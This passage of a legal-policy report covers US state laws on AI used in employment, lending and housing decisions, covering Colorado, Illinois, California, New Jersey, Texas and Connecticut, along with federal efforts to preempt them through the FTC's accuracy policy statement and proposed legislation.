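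National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules cover loan servicing and debt collection, so a borrower denied a repayment plan by software has the same rights as a rejected applicant. The rules also list the factors that determine whether human review is commercially reasonable: the potential harm to the consumer, the cost, technical feasibility, and whether the company has qualified staff. A company that refuses human review must support its decision with specific evidence, which should stop large landlords from rejecting every request as too expensive.

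The rules become final 20 days after the state publishes them, which it can do only after the attorney general issues a formal opinion. The state would have to publish them by about 12 December for them to be final on 1 January.

### The lawsuit after the new law

xAI's case is still open. Under the court's order, the company has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction and amend its complaint, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). That gives it until about 17 December. HR Dive's account of the order was slightly different, with the 28 days running from either new rules or replacement legislation. If xAI files, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the judge rules. Enforcement on 1 January is therefore very unlikely if xAI goes ahead. The firm, writing on 27 November, stressed that it might not.

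The replacement law leaves less to challenge in an amended complaint. It drops the definition of algorithmic discrimination, including the diversity exception on which xAI based its equal-protection claim. It also drops the duty to prevent unequal outcomes, on which the Justice Department's claim depended. xAI could still argue that the notice and documentation requirements compel speech, but courts usually give states more latitude to require factual disclosures about a commercial service. It could also repeat its objection to Colorado regulating companies outside the state.

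xAI's larger difficulty may be showing that the law affects it. The law's definition excludes a general chatbot if its developer does not market it for consequential decisions and forbids that use. If Grok fits this description, xAI would have few duties to challenge. A company that sells tenant-screening or hiring software would be a more natural challenger.

The order restrains the attorney general but not private plaintiffs. The provisions on dividing fault and voiding indemnity clauses apply in lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination law. Unless a court blocks those provisions too, a rejected tenant or job applicant could rely on them for decisions made on or after 1 January.

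## Laws and regulations in other states

Outside Colorado, states have taken four approaches to AI. Illinois, California and New Jersey expressly applied their civil-rights statutes to it. California's privacy regulator and Connecticut's legislators focused on informing people about software used to evaluate them. Texas banned discriminatory AI only when the discrimination is intentional. Several attorneys general have relied on decades-old consumer-protection statutes.

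### AI in civil-rights law

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in August 2024 through *Public Act 103-0804* (HB 3773), effective 1 January 2026. Under the amendment, an employer violates civil rights, even unintentionally, if it uses AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal or the terms of work. Employers also may not use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected class, and they must give notice that they use AI for these decisions. The Act covers almost any employer with one or more employees in the state for 20 weeks a year, including many firms too small for Title VII.

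The ban protects "employees", and the only applicants the Act's definition of that word mentions are those for apprenticeships. An employer could therefore argue that an ordinary job applicant has no claim, much as Workday argued about the federal age-discrimination statute. The argument is weaker in Illinois because the sentence containing the ban also lists recruitment and hiring, which mostly affect people who are not yet employees.

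Individuals can enforce the ban by filing a charge with the state's human-rights authorities or a civil complaint in court, as SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act* explains. The duty to give notice is harder to enforce because nobody has settled what a notice must contain. In May 2026 the state's Department of Human Rights proposed rules that would have required notice whenever an employer used AI "to influence or facilitate" a covered decision, a wider test than Colorado's. National Law Review's *Illinois Postpones Proposed Regulations on AI in Employment* (2026) reports that the department withdrew the proposal on 2 June, saying only that it needed to work with other state agencies. The duty remains in force, as Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) notes.

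HB 3773 does not require a bias audit, gives employers no credit for conducting one, and contains no business-necessity defence. A second Illinois law, SB 3777, does contain that defence. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 31 July 2026, and Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts Laws Codifying Disparate Impact And Requiring Jury Duty Pay* (2026) attributes it at least partly to the federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement. From 1 January 2027, employers, employment agencies and unions may not use "criteria or methods" with a discriminatory effect unless they can establish the business-necessity defence used under Title VII. As under Title VII, an applicant can respond to that defence by showing a less discriminatory alternative. The definition of "criteria or methods" includes groups of practices, according to IICLE's *Employment Labor Law Flashpoints* (2026), which should help an applicant challenge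 a scoring model as a whole.

Legislators did not change the wording of HB 3773 when they passed SB 3777, so it is unclear whether the new defence also applies to the ban on discriminatory AI. A court would probably apply it, since otherwise an employer could lawfully use a paper test but not software that applied the same test. Until a court confirms this, an applicant has good reason to sue under both laws.

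SB 3777 requires more of lenders than the federal housing test does. A lender must prove both that its criteria serve a substantial, legitimate interest and that no less discriminatory practice would serve that interest, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Disparate Impact Standard for Credit Decisions* (2026). Under the federal test, the plaintiff must prove that a less discriminatory practice would serve the interest. A lender that could have added verified rent payments to its model, for example, would have to explain in an Illinois court why that would not have worked. The law does not define "financial institution", so online lenders that are not banks may argue that it does not cover them.

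California adapted its existing employment-discrimination rules without passing a statute. Its Civil Rights Council secured final approval for the regulations in June 2025, and they took effect on 1 October, according to the council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). They prohibit the use of automated decision systems that discriminate against applicants or employees on a protected basis. Employers must keep data from these systems for at least four years, according to Akin's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025), so a plaintiff has records to demand. The Civil Rights Department can act on a complaint, and individuals can sue after getting a notice from the department.

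The regulations also treat an outside company as an employer's agent if it performs a function that employers traditionally perform, such as screening applicants. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that business agents with at least five employees can be directly liable. Together, the regulations and the ruling support the theory that Judge Lin accepted in the Workday case. The liability of a developer that sells a model without screening anyone is less certain. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025) reports that the council left the legislature to decide how much liability AI developers should face.

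Bias testing matters more under these regulations than under the Illinois statutes. In a discrimination case, evidence of testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to both the claim and any defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. An employer that found a gap and closed it has a better defence, though not a guaranteed one. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist et al., 2025) slightly overstates the rule by listing testing as a requirement. Bloomberg Government's headline, *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits*, is more accurate, because an employer that never tests breaks no rule but gives the plaintiff an argument. This partly corrects the incentive under federal law not to test for fear of creating evidence.

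New Jersey's regulations cover the widest range of decisions. The Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and interpret the state's Law Against Discrimination, which covers employment, housing, lending and services to the public. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Codifies Existing Disparate-Impact Rules* (2025) says the rules largely restate the three-step test the state's Supreme Court already used. Ogletree Deakins notes that a company has to support its justification with empirical evidence. A vendor's assurance that its tool finds good workers would therefore not be enough.

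New Jersey's regulations cover AI in hiring in the most detail. They define automated employment decision tools as anything that "aims to automate, aid, or replace human decision-making", which would include a score that a recruiter only glances at. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD* (2025) lists the regulations' examples: software that screens CVs, tools that analyse faces or video, and online forms that filter applicants by when they can work. Even a filter on working hours can exclude someone who keeps the Sabbath or needs regular medical treatment.

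In New Jersey, an employer that buys a biased tool may be liable even if it took reasonable steps to prevent discrimination, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. *New Jersey Disparate Impact Rules* (Boudjalis, 2026) reports that the state repeated in March 2026 that employers are responsible for tools their vendors supply. Testing is therefore not a defence in itself, though a test that validates the tool can supply the empirical evidence the employer needs. People can complain to the Division on Civil Rights or sue in state court.

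### Notice, opt-out and access

Civil-rights laws help people who suspect discrimination, and privacy regulators have tried to help at an earlier stage by letting people find out that businesses are using software to evaluate them. In September 2025 California approved the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, work and health care, and apply to employees and job applicants as well as customers.

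A person gets three rights:

1. Before using the technology, the business must explain in a notice what it uses it for and how it works.
2. The person can usually opt out, in which case the business must decide some other way.
3. Afterwards, the person can ask how the system reached its output and how the business used that output to decide about them.

The exceptions remove much of the second right. A business need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An employer need not offer one if it uses a tool solely to assess whether an applicant can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception would need some evidence that the tool works, which New York City's audit law does not require.

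The definition is a larger limit on the Californian rules, which apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not cover a business if someone who understands the output analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. In Colorado, by contrast, a score can trigger duties even when a manager makes the final decision. An employer could avoid the Californian rules by assigning a trained reviewer to every case, which might benefit applicants. It could also avoid them by exaggerating its recruiters' role, which applicants could not easily check.

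The rules apply mainly to larger for-profit businesses, and the underlying privacy statute exempts much of the data that federal financial-privacy and credit-reporting laws cover. Dana, refused by an online lender, would therefore gain little from them. The privacy agency and the attorney general enforce the rules, and individuals cannot sue over them. The agency has shown some interest in job applicants. In September 2025 it fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million for several privacy violations, including a failure to tell applicants about their rights.

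Connecticut requires only notice, and only in employment. Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate* (2026) reports that employers will have to give workers and applicants details about their AI decision tools, including the types and sources of personal data involved. Employers can contract with the tool's developer to provide the notices. The statute, SB 5, applies to systems whose output is "a substantial factor" in making or materially influencing an employment decision (Mondaq, 2026). It requires no risk assessments and does not address "algorithmic discrimination" (Holland & Knight, 2026).

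Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill in late May 2026, but these duties cover only systems that an employer deploys on or after 1 October 2027. An employer that switched on a tool in September 2027 might therefore argue that it owes nobody a notice. ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* explains that only the attorney general can enforce the duties, through the state's unfair-trade-practices law. An applicant who never gets a notice cannot sue over it and probably would not know one was due.

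Legislators also created a voluntary programme in which outside bodies assess AI models. *Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use of AI in Employment* (King and Ray, 2026) describes the whole approach as encouraging audits without requiring them.

### Texas and proof of intent

The December 2024 first draft of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act resembled Colorado's original law. It would have imposed duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination and required impact assessments of high-risk systems, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2024). In March 2025 its author, Representative Giovanni Capriglione, replaced it with a much lighter bill. Fisher Phillips' *Texas Two-Step* links the new approach to the federal government's effort to narrow disparate-impact law. The lighter bill, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, passed the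 Senate 31–0 and took effect on 1 January 2026.

The Texas Act bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. A disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show that intent. Intentional discrimination was already illegal in Texas, as Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* points out, so the ban mainly adds a new enforcer and new penalties. Insurers are largely exempt, and a federally insured bank counts as compliant if it follows banking law.

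Only the attorney general can sue, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. The Act also has the most generous testing defence of the state laws discussed here. A defendant is not liable if it discovers the violation through its own testing, through feedback from others or by following state agencies' guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as NIST's. This defence fits the offence badly, because a company that discriminates on purpose already knows it is doing so. It makes more sense for a large firm, where managers may not know that an engineer has done this. A vendor is also not liable when someone else uses its system to discriminate.

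Suppose a warehouse company uses the same vendor's software to hire in Chicago and Dallas. The software predicts which applicants will stay for a year, partly from their ZIP codes, because past workers who lived far away tended to leave sooner. In each city, 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants apply. The software passes 500 of the white applicants and 300 of the Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.60 that nobody at the company wanted.

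In Chicago, the company must tell applicants that it uses AI. A rejected Black applicant can challenge the tool's effect without showing a discriminatory motive. From January 2027, the company can answer that keeping staff is a business necessity and that the tool predicts who will stay. She can reply that the company could ask applicants whether they can reach the site by six in the morning instead of using ZIP codes. The company would probably lose on that point if the simpler question predicts almost as well. The separate ban on using ZIP codes "as a proxy" is less certain to apply, because the company would argue that it used them as a proxy for commuting distance, not race.

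In Dallas, the company does not have to notify her, since the Act's disclosure duties apply only to government agencies and health care. She cannot sue under the Act, but she can complain through the attorney general's website. The attorney general can then demand a description of the system, the data behind it and any performance metrics. The gap of 200 applicants would not prove a violation on its own. He would also need evidence of a discriminatory motive, such as an email showing that a manager had kept ZIP codes in the model because they kept Black applicants out.

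The Act does not repeal older law, so the applicant in Dallas can still bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VII or Texas's own employment-discrimination statute, but she has fewer ways to learn that she has a claim. The practical difference between the two cities is therefore smaller than it would appear from the two AI statutes alone, but only for someone who already suspects the software of discriminating.

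### Consumer-protection law without a new statute

Several attorneys general say they can act without an AI statute. Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell said in an April 2024 advisory that the state's ban on unfair and deceptive practices covers AI, including false claims about a system's quality, safety or freedom from bias. Oregon's attorney general published similar guidance that December, and California's followed in January 2025. New Jersey's guidance, also from January 2025, concerned discrimination and, according to Mondaq's *Attention New Jersey Employers*, created no new duties. Such guidance doesn't bind courts, but a company that ignores it will find it harder to claim it had no warning.

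Campbell's settlement with Earnest showed that this approach can be applied to a biased lending model. The best-known case against an AI vendor is from Texas, where Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies on 18 September 2024, fifteen months before the new Act took effect. Pieces is a Dallas company whose generative AI summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time.

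Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement the model makes up, and in a patient's notes it could lead to the wrong treatment. Paxton alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals, in breach of the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, if it advertises such a figure, it must explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor to check it. It must also tell customers about the product's training data, its limitations and any harmful uses the company knows or should know of.

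Those last terms closely resemble what Colorado will require of developers. Paxton obtained them from a single company under a 1970s statute that does not mention AI, and he did not have to prove that any patient was harmed. His theory had the same limit as the FTC's deception cases because it depended on an advertised number. The settlement also gave patients no right to learn that AI had summarised their records.

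### Bills that failed, and one that came back

Virginia came closest to enacting a law like Colorado's. HB 2094 would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, with impact assessments, notices and a chance to appeal. It was narrower than Colorado's first act because it covered a system only if its output was the principal basis for an important decision. The bill passed the Senate by 21 votes to 19, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March 2025. He argued that it would burden businesses and cost the state jobs and investment, and that laws on discrimination, privacy and data use already protected consumers.

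Youngkin's point about existing law is partly right, since Title VII and the Fair Housing Act cover many of the decisions on Virginia's list. But those statutes don't require a company to examine its software before using it, which was the main requirement HB 2094 would have added.

Businesses and governors also opposed AI bills in Democratic states. California's AB 2930, which would have required impact assessments of automated decision tools, died in the state Senate in August 2024. Connecticut's Senate passed broader AI bills in 2024 and 2025, but both died in the House while Governor Lamont, a Democrat, opposed them. SB 5 is the narrower version that remained after legislators dropped the duty to prevent discrimination.

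California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated management, in October 2025. The bill would have required human oversight of dismissals and discipline, and notices about software used in almost any employment decision. Newsom objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools (Elletson 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He also wanted to see first how well the privacy regulations worked.

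The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, then introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not fire or discipline anyone solely on the output of an automated system. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that when an employer relies "primarily" on such an output, a human must corroborate it from the underlying information or from other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate or misleading, the employer cannot use it. The employee must get written notice and can ask for a description of their own data that the system used.

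Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because her scan rate has halved. A supervisor who checks the shift records and finds that her scanner was broken would have to disregard the recommendation. The protection is weaker if the supervisor checks only the faulty scans, because the law lets the reviewer rely on the same information that produced the output. An employer can also claim that the software was only one factor among several. SB 7 would have covered hiring and independent contractors, but this law does not, so it does not protect rejected applicants or delivery-app drivers. The state's labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors will enforce it, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026).

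### The laws compared, and enforcement so far

| Law | Who must comply | Standard | Who enforces it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California employment regulations | Employers with five or more employees, and their agents | No discrimination, including by effect; testing counts as evidence | Civil Rights Department and individuals | 1 October 2025 |
| New Jersey disparate-impact rules | Employers, landlords, lenders and others | No unjustified disparate impact | Division on Civil Rights and individuals | 15 December 2025 |
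| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers with one or more employees | No discriminatory effect from AI; notice | State human-rights agencies and individuals | 1 January 2026 |
| Texas HB 149 | Developers and deployers | No intentional discrimination | Attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 3777 | Employers, employment agencies, unions, lenders, some public accommodations | No unjustified disparate impact | State human-rights agencies and individuals | 1 January 2027 |
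| California privacy regulations | Mainly larger for-profit businesses | Notice, opt-out and access | Privacy agency and attorney general | 1 January 2027 for automated decisions |
| California SB 947 | Employers | Human corroboration of firing and discipline | Labour commissioner, attorney general, local prosecutors | 1 July 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Employers | Notice | Attorney general | Tools deployed from 1 October 2027 |

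Four of these eight laws have not yet taken effect, and the others are at most a little over a year old. The prominent results so far, against Pieces, Earnest and Tractor Supply, all rest on older or more general laws. Charges that workers file with state agencies usually stay private unless they reach a court, so early complaints under the Illinois and New Jersey provisions may not be public yet.

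The Texas legislature gave the attorney general until 1 September 2026, eight months after the ban took effect, to put up the complaints page on which his HB 149 investigations depend. In California, the pending claims against Workday under the state's employment-discrimination statute may produce the first ruling on what the council's regulations mean for a vendor. Most of the job applications at issue predate the regulations, however, so Judge Lin may have to decide whether the regulations changed the law or only explained it, as the council's members insisted.

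## Federal efforts to override state AI laws

Congress could override most of these state laws with one sentence in a statute. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to override them since 2025 through legislation, lawsuits, conditions on grants, and a theory that some state laws conflict with the Federal Trade Commission Act. Congress has not passed a general override. How far the other methods can go depends on preemption, the constitutional doctrine that governs when federal law displaces state law.

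### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can say in a statute that it overrides state law, which is called express preemption. The Fair Credit Reporting Act has several such clauses, including one that stops states from passing new laws that shorten the 30 days a credit bureau has to investigate a dispute. Congress can also regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room to add their own rules, as it did with nuclear safety.

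Under conflict preemption, a federal law can override a state law even without an express preemption clause. This happens when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. Courts are reluctant to find such conflicts. In Wyeth v. Levine (2009), a Vermont musician who lost her arm after an injection sued the drug's maker under state law over its warnings. The company said it could not obey both Vermont law and the label approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Supreme Court disagreed, because the company could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's approval. The FDA had declared that its approvals preempted such suits, but the Court refused to defer to that view, partly because the agency had reversed its long-standing position without a reasoned explanation.

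The main civil-rights statutes preserve state law. Title VII leaves state discrimination laws in place unless they require or permit something it forbids, and the Fair Housing Act and ECOA have similar clauses. Section 5 of the FTC Act has neither a preemption clause nor a detailed scheme that would occupy the field. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* concludes that the FTC can therefore rely only on conflict preemption.

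An executive order cannot displace state law by itself. The president can direct agencies and set their enforcement priorities, but the power to make law binding on states must come from the Constitution or Congress. In the 1952 Youngstown case, the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority, even during a war. An agency can preempt state law with a binding regulation, but only within the powers Congress gave it.

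### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Adam Thierer of R Street had proposed such a "learning period" the year before. The clause would have exempted general laws that treated AI like any comparable tool, such as a state's ordinary ban on job discrimination, but not New York City's bias audit requirement or Colorado's first AI Act.

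Senate Republicans tied the ban to federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz of Texas, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the clause. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they had lost. Still, supporters could not pass the ban through a simple-majority process, and a later attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, as Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* recounts.

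### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which tries to reach a similar result without Congress. He gave his administration four main tasks:

1. The Justice Department was to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, on the ground that their AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with federal rules or are otherwise unlawful.
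2. The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome state laws and deny those states part of the money in a $42 billion broadband programme, as far as the law allows. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants.
3. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC was to explain when Section 5 preempts "state laws that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", in the words IAPP quotes.
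4. The president's advisers were to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws.

Each method has a legal limit. The task force has to persuade a judge, and no court ruled on the merits of the Justice Department's arguments against Colorado in xAI's suit. A state that refuses the grant conditions loses the money but keeps its law. It could also challenge the conditions in court, since the Supreme Court has held that Congress must state grant conditions clearly enough for a state to know what it is accepting. Conditions that an agency adds on its own are even easier to challenge.

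Trump's order asks for an FTC statement in one section and for legislation preempting state law in the next. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three groups that campaign on technology and free expression, argue that he would not have needed the legislation if the statement could displace state law.

The order still had a political effect. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) lists it and the lawsuit among the pressures on the working group that wrote Colorado's replacement act. They were not the only cause, since Governor Polis had wanted a narrower law from the day he signed the first one.

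### The White House framework of March 2026

The White House published its legislative proposal, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, on 20 March 2026. It asks Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI, from unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it, and from penalising developers for what other people do with their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and control over their own use of AI.

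State discrimination law would survive because rejecting a job applicant because of race is illegal with or without software. But a person can usually reject someone lawfully without giving a reason, so a statute based on this framework could end Colorado's duty to describe the software's role. The protection for developers could also undo Colorado's rule that courts divide fault between a landlord and the vendor whose score it used. A tenant like Rosa would keep her claim against the landlord but might lose her claim against the company that designed the score. The framework has no legal force, and a bill based on it would have to define how much these phrases cover.

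### The FTC's theory of accuracy

The FTC carried out its part of the order on 1 July 2026. By a vote of 2 to 0, the commissioners proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' outputs, and the FTC (2026) named Colorado's law in the announcement. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, at volume 91, page 41,638. The argument has five steps:

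1. AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to give the best output they can.
2. Users therefore reasonably expect accuracy.
3. A company that designs its system to pursue some other objective, and does not tell users, is likely to mislead them about something that matters to them.
4. The company's motive is irrelevant, so it cannot defend itself by saying that it was complying with state law.
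5. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, and the conflict preempts it.

The commissioners are targeting deliberate design, such as a developer secretly training a model to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" when users ask factual questions. Hallucinations that result from technical limits do not violate Section 5 on their own, but a company can still break the law by misstating how often they happen. Texas brought a similar case against Pieces over its advertised error rate. According to Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), companies may also block content that the First Amendment clearly does not protect, such as child pornography, and limit their systems to prevent cyberattacks.

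A company can avoid liability by disclosing its objectives, but the commissioners want more than a line in the terms of service. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains that the disclosure must be more prominent and persistent the further the system departs from what users expect. A notice that appears only once is unlikely to be enough. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that it isn't clear whether a company could simply state that it designs its outputs to comply with anti-discrimination law.

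### Where the argument holds

The first four steps are partly sound. If a shopping assistant promises impartial advice but secretly favours products whose makers pay for placement, its operator is deceiving customers in the ordinary sense. The joint comment accepts that deception law may apply when a company advertises one thing and secretly builds another. Sayyed (2026), writing for TechFreedom, a think tank usually sceptical of technology regulation, says that the proposal addresses "a genuine consumer protection concern" and that several parts deserve support, but finds that other parts depart significantly from the FTC's 1983 policy on deception.

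There is little evidence of what users expect. The commissioners cite a finding that people accept AI outputs without further checking more than 90 percent of the time, but that measures how often people check, not what they believe a developer was aiming for. The joint comment says that the FTC cites no survey of consumers' understanding and no complaint data. It also points out that the companies advertise different things. The FTC itself quotes xAI promoting Grok as "truth-seeking" and Anthropic promoting Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". A customer who chooses between them on that basis is not assuming that all developers have the same priorities.

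The free-speech objection is that "accuracy" has no neutral meaning for a chatbot answering a contested question. Developers make choices about values whenever they train a model to respond to people, so the FTC has no unaltered version to compare it with. The joint comment draws an analogy to a federal agency telling newspapers to stop subordinating accuracy to ideology or carry a prominent disclaimer. The FTC would probably answer, as Arnold & Porter expects, that it is policing misleading commercial claims, not editorial judgement. That answer works where a company made a specific promise, but much less well where the FTC has inferred one from the general tone of AI marketing.

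### The step to preempting Colorado

The fifth step is the weakest. Nobody disputes that a state law requiring deception would conflict with Section 5, but it is an open question whether Colorado has such a law.

Colorado's replacement act doesn't require any company to change an output. It dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, kept notices, correction and human review, and added the rule on dividing fault. The commissioners acknowledged in a footnote that Colorado had "materially revised" the law, but wrote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". They reason that a developer who may be liable for a customer's discrimination will quietly alter its system to reduce the risk.

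Suppose the vendor that scored Rosa does that, counting on-time rent payments and giving less weight to a short credit history because it fears a discrimination suit. Its customer is the landlord, and it has deceived the landlord only if it conceals the change while claiming to predict missed rent as accurately as possible. Colorado's law does not require concealment, and it obliges developers to tell deployers what their systems are for, what data they use and what their limits are, and to report material updates. The vendor can comply with both the state law and Section 5 by describing the new model honestly. It has also promised nothing about accuracy to Rosa, who never chose the software.

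The FTC could fall back on obstacle preemption. As Arnold & Porter suggests, it might argue that state liability makes hidden distortion more likely, since developers will alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. But federal law creates the same pressure, because Title VII and the Fair Housing Act both allow disparate-impact claims and a vendor may be sued under either. If fear of such claims were an obstacle to Section 5, Congress itself would have created the obstacle. Mondaq adds that the Illinois Human Rights Act and California's employment regulations may be open to challenge on the same theory. Taken that far, the FTC's argument would threaten the state civil-rights laws that Title VII expressly preserves.

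The FTC's examples also don't match the Colorado law it is targeting. The commissioners worry about chatbots that distort answers to factual questions, but the law covers systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It excludes general chatbots not marketed for those purposes.

The theory also depends on the idea that reducing a disparity makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that removing bias makes systems more accurate. Both claims are too general. In the earlier lending example, adding verified rent payments reduced both the disparity and defaults, while a heavy penalty for disparity raised defaults. A tool can also match its training data perfectly and still be a poor guide. For example, a hiring model that accurately reproduces the choices of biased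 managers may be wrong about who would do the job well.

### Whether the FTC has the power

EPIC (2026) argues that the FTC has not shown how obeying a state law deceives anybody and that it has no authority to preempt state law. In EPIC's view, much of the conduct the states regulate is more likely to be deceptive under Section 5 than compliance with the state laws is.

The joint comment argues that Congress allowed the FTC to issue general policy statements separately from binding rules, and that a statement imposes no duties. The nearest precedent is the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to enforce its 2005 internet policy statement against Comcast, which had interfered with customers' file-sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the FCC's order in 2010 because the agency had not tied it to a responsibility that Congress had given it. The FTC's proposal cites one preemption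 case, Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline (1988). In that case, Congress had given a federal agency detailed control over the natural-gas pipeline industry, but Section 5 gives the FTC no such control over AI.

The comment also relies on the rule that Congress must speak clearly before an agency can claim a power of great economic and political importance. Opponents used similar reasoning against Lina Khan's view that discrimination is an unfair practice. Ferguson's commissioners abandoned her theory, but they too read a large new power into an old general phrase.

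Some groups that favour federal uniformity liked the goal of the FTC's proposal better than its method. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, agreed with the FTC in its comment that uniform national policies may protect consumers and competition better than a patchwork of state laws. CyberScoop reviewed dozens of comments and found that even the proposal's ideological allies worried it could lead to political censorship of AI outputs.

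The public comment period closed on 31 July 2026. It is not clear whether the commissioners have since adopted a final version, but the Federal Register would carry a notice if they had. Adoption would not change the statement's legal weight. A company that Colorado sued could raise the theory in its defence, but the judge would interpret Section 5 independently, as Loper Bright requires. The statement may affect companies before any court rules, because an FTC investigation is expensive even when the agency's theory is doubtful. The commissioners conceded that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw", and cautious developers may respond by doing less to test for bias and correct it.

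### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of a narrower override, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* notes that the draft left alone state laws on what happens once a model is in use.

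That line would have protected most of the laws on hiring, lending and housing. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law requiring AI companies to publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Opposition came from both sides. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

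On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced part of the plan as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. The bill addresses the risk that the most powerful AI models contribute to a catastrophe. It would let the Secretary of Commerce temporarily suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the bill still in committee in September.

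According to PolicyRisk's summary, the bill's preemption clause, Section 9(b), would bar states from creating new substantive obligations for AI developers in three areas: transparency about risks, outside auditing and verification, and reporting of incidents involving catastrophic risks. The bill's savings clauses would still let states enforce general laws that do not single out developers, regulate how deployers and users apply AI, protect children, and set conditions for their own purchases.

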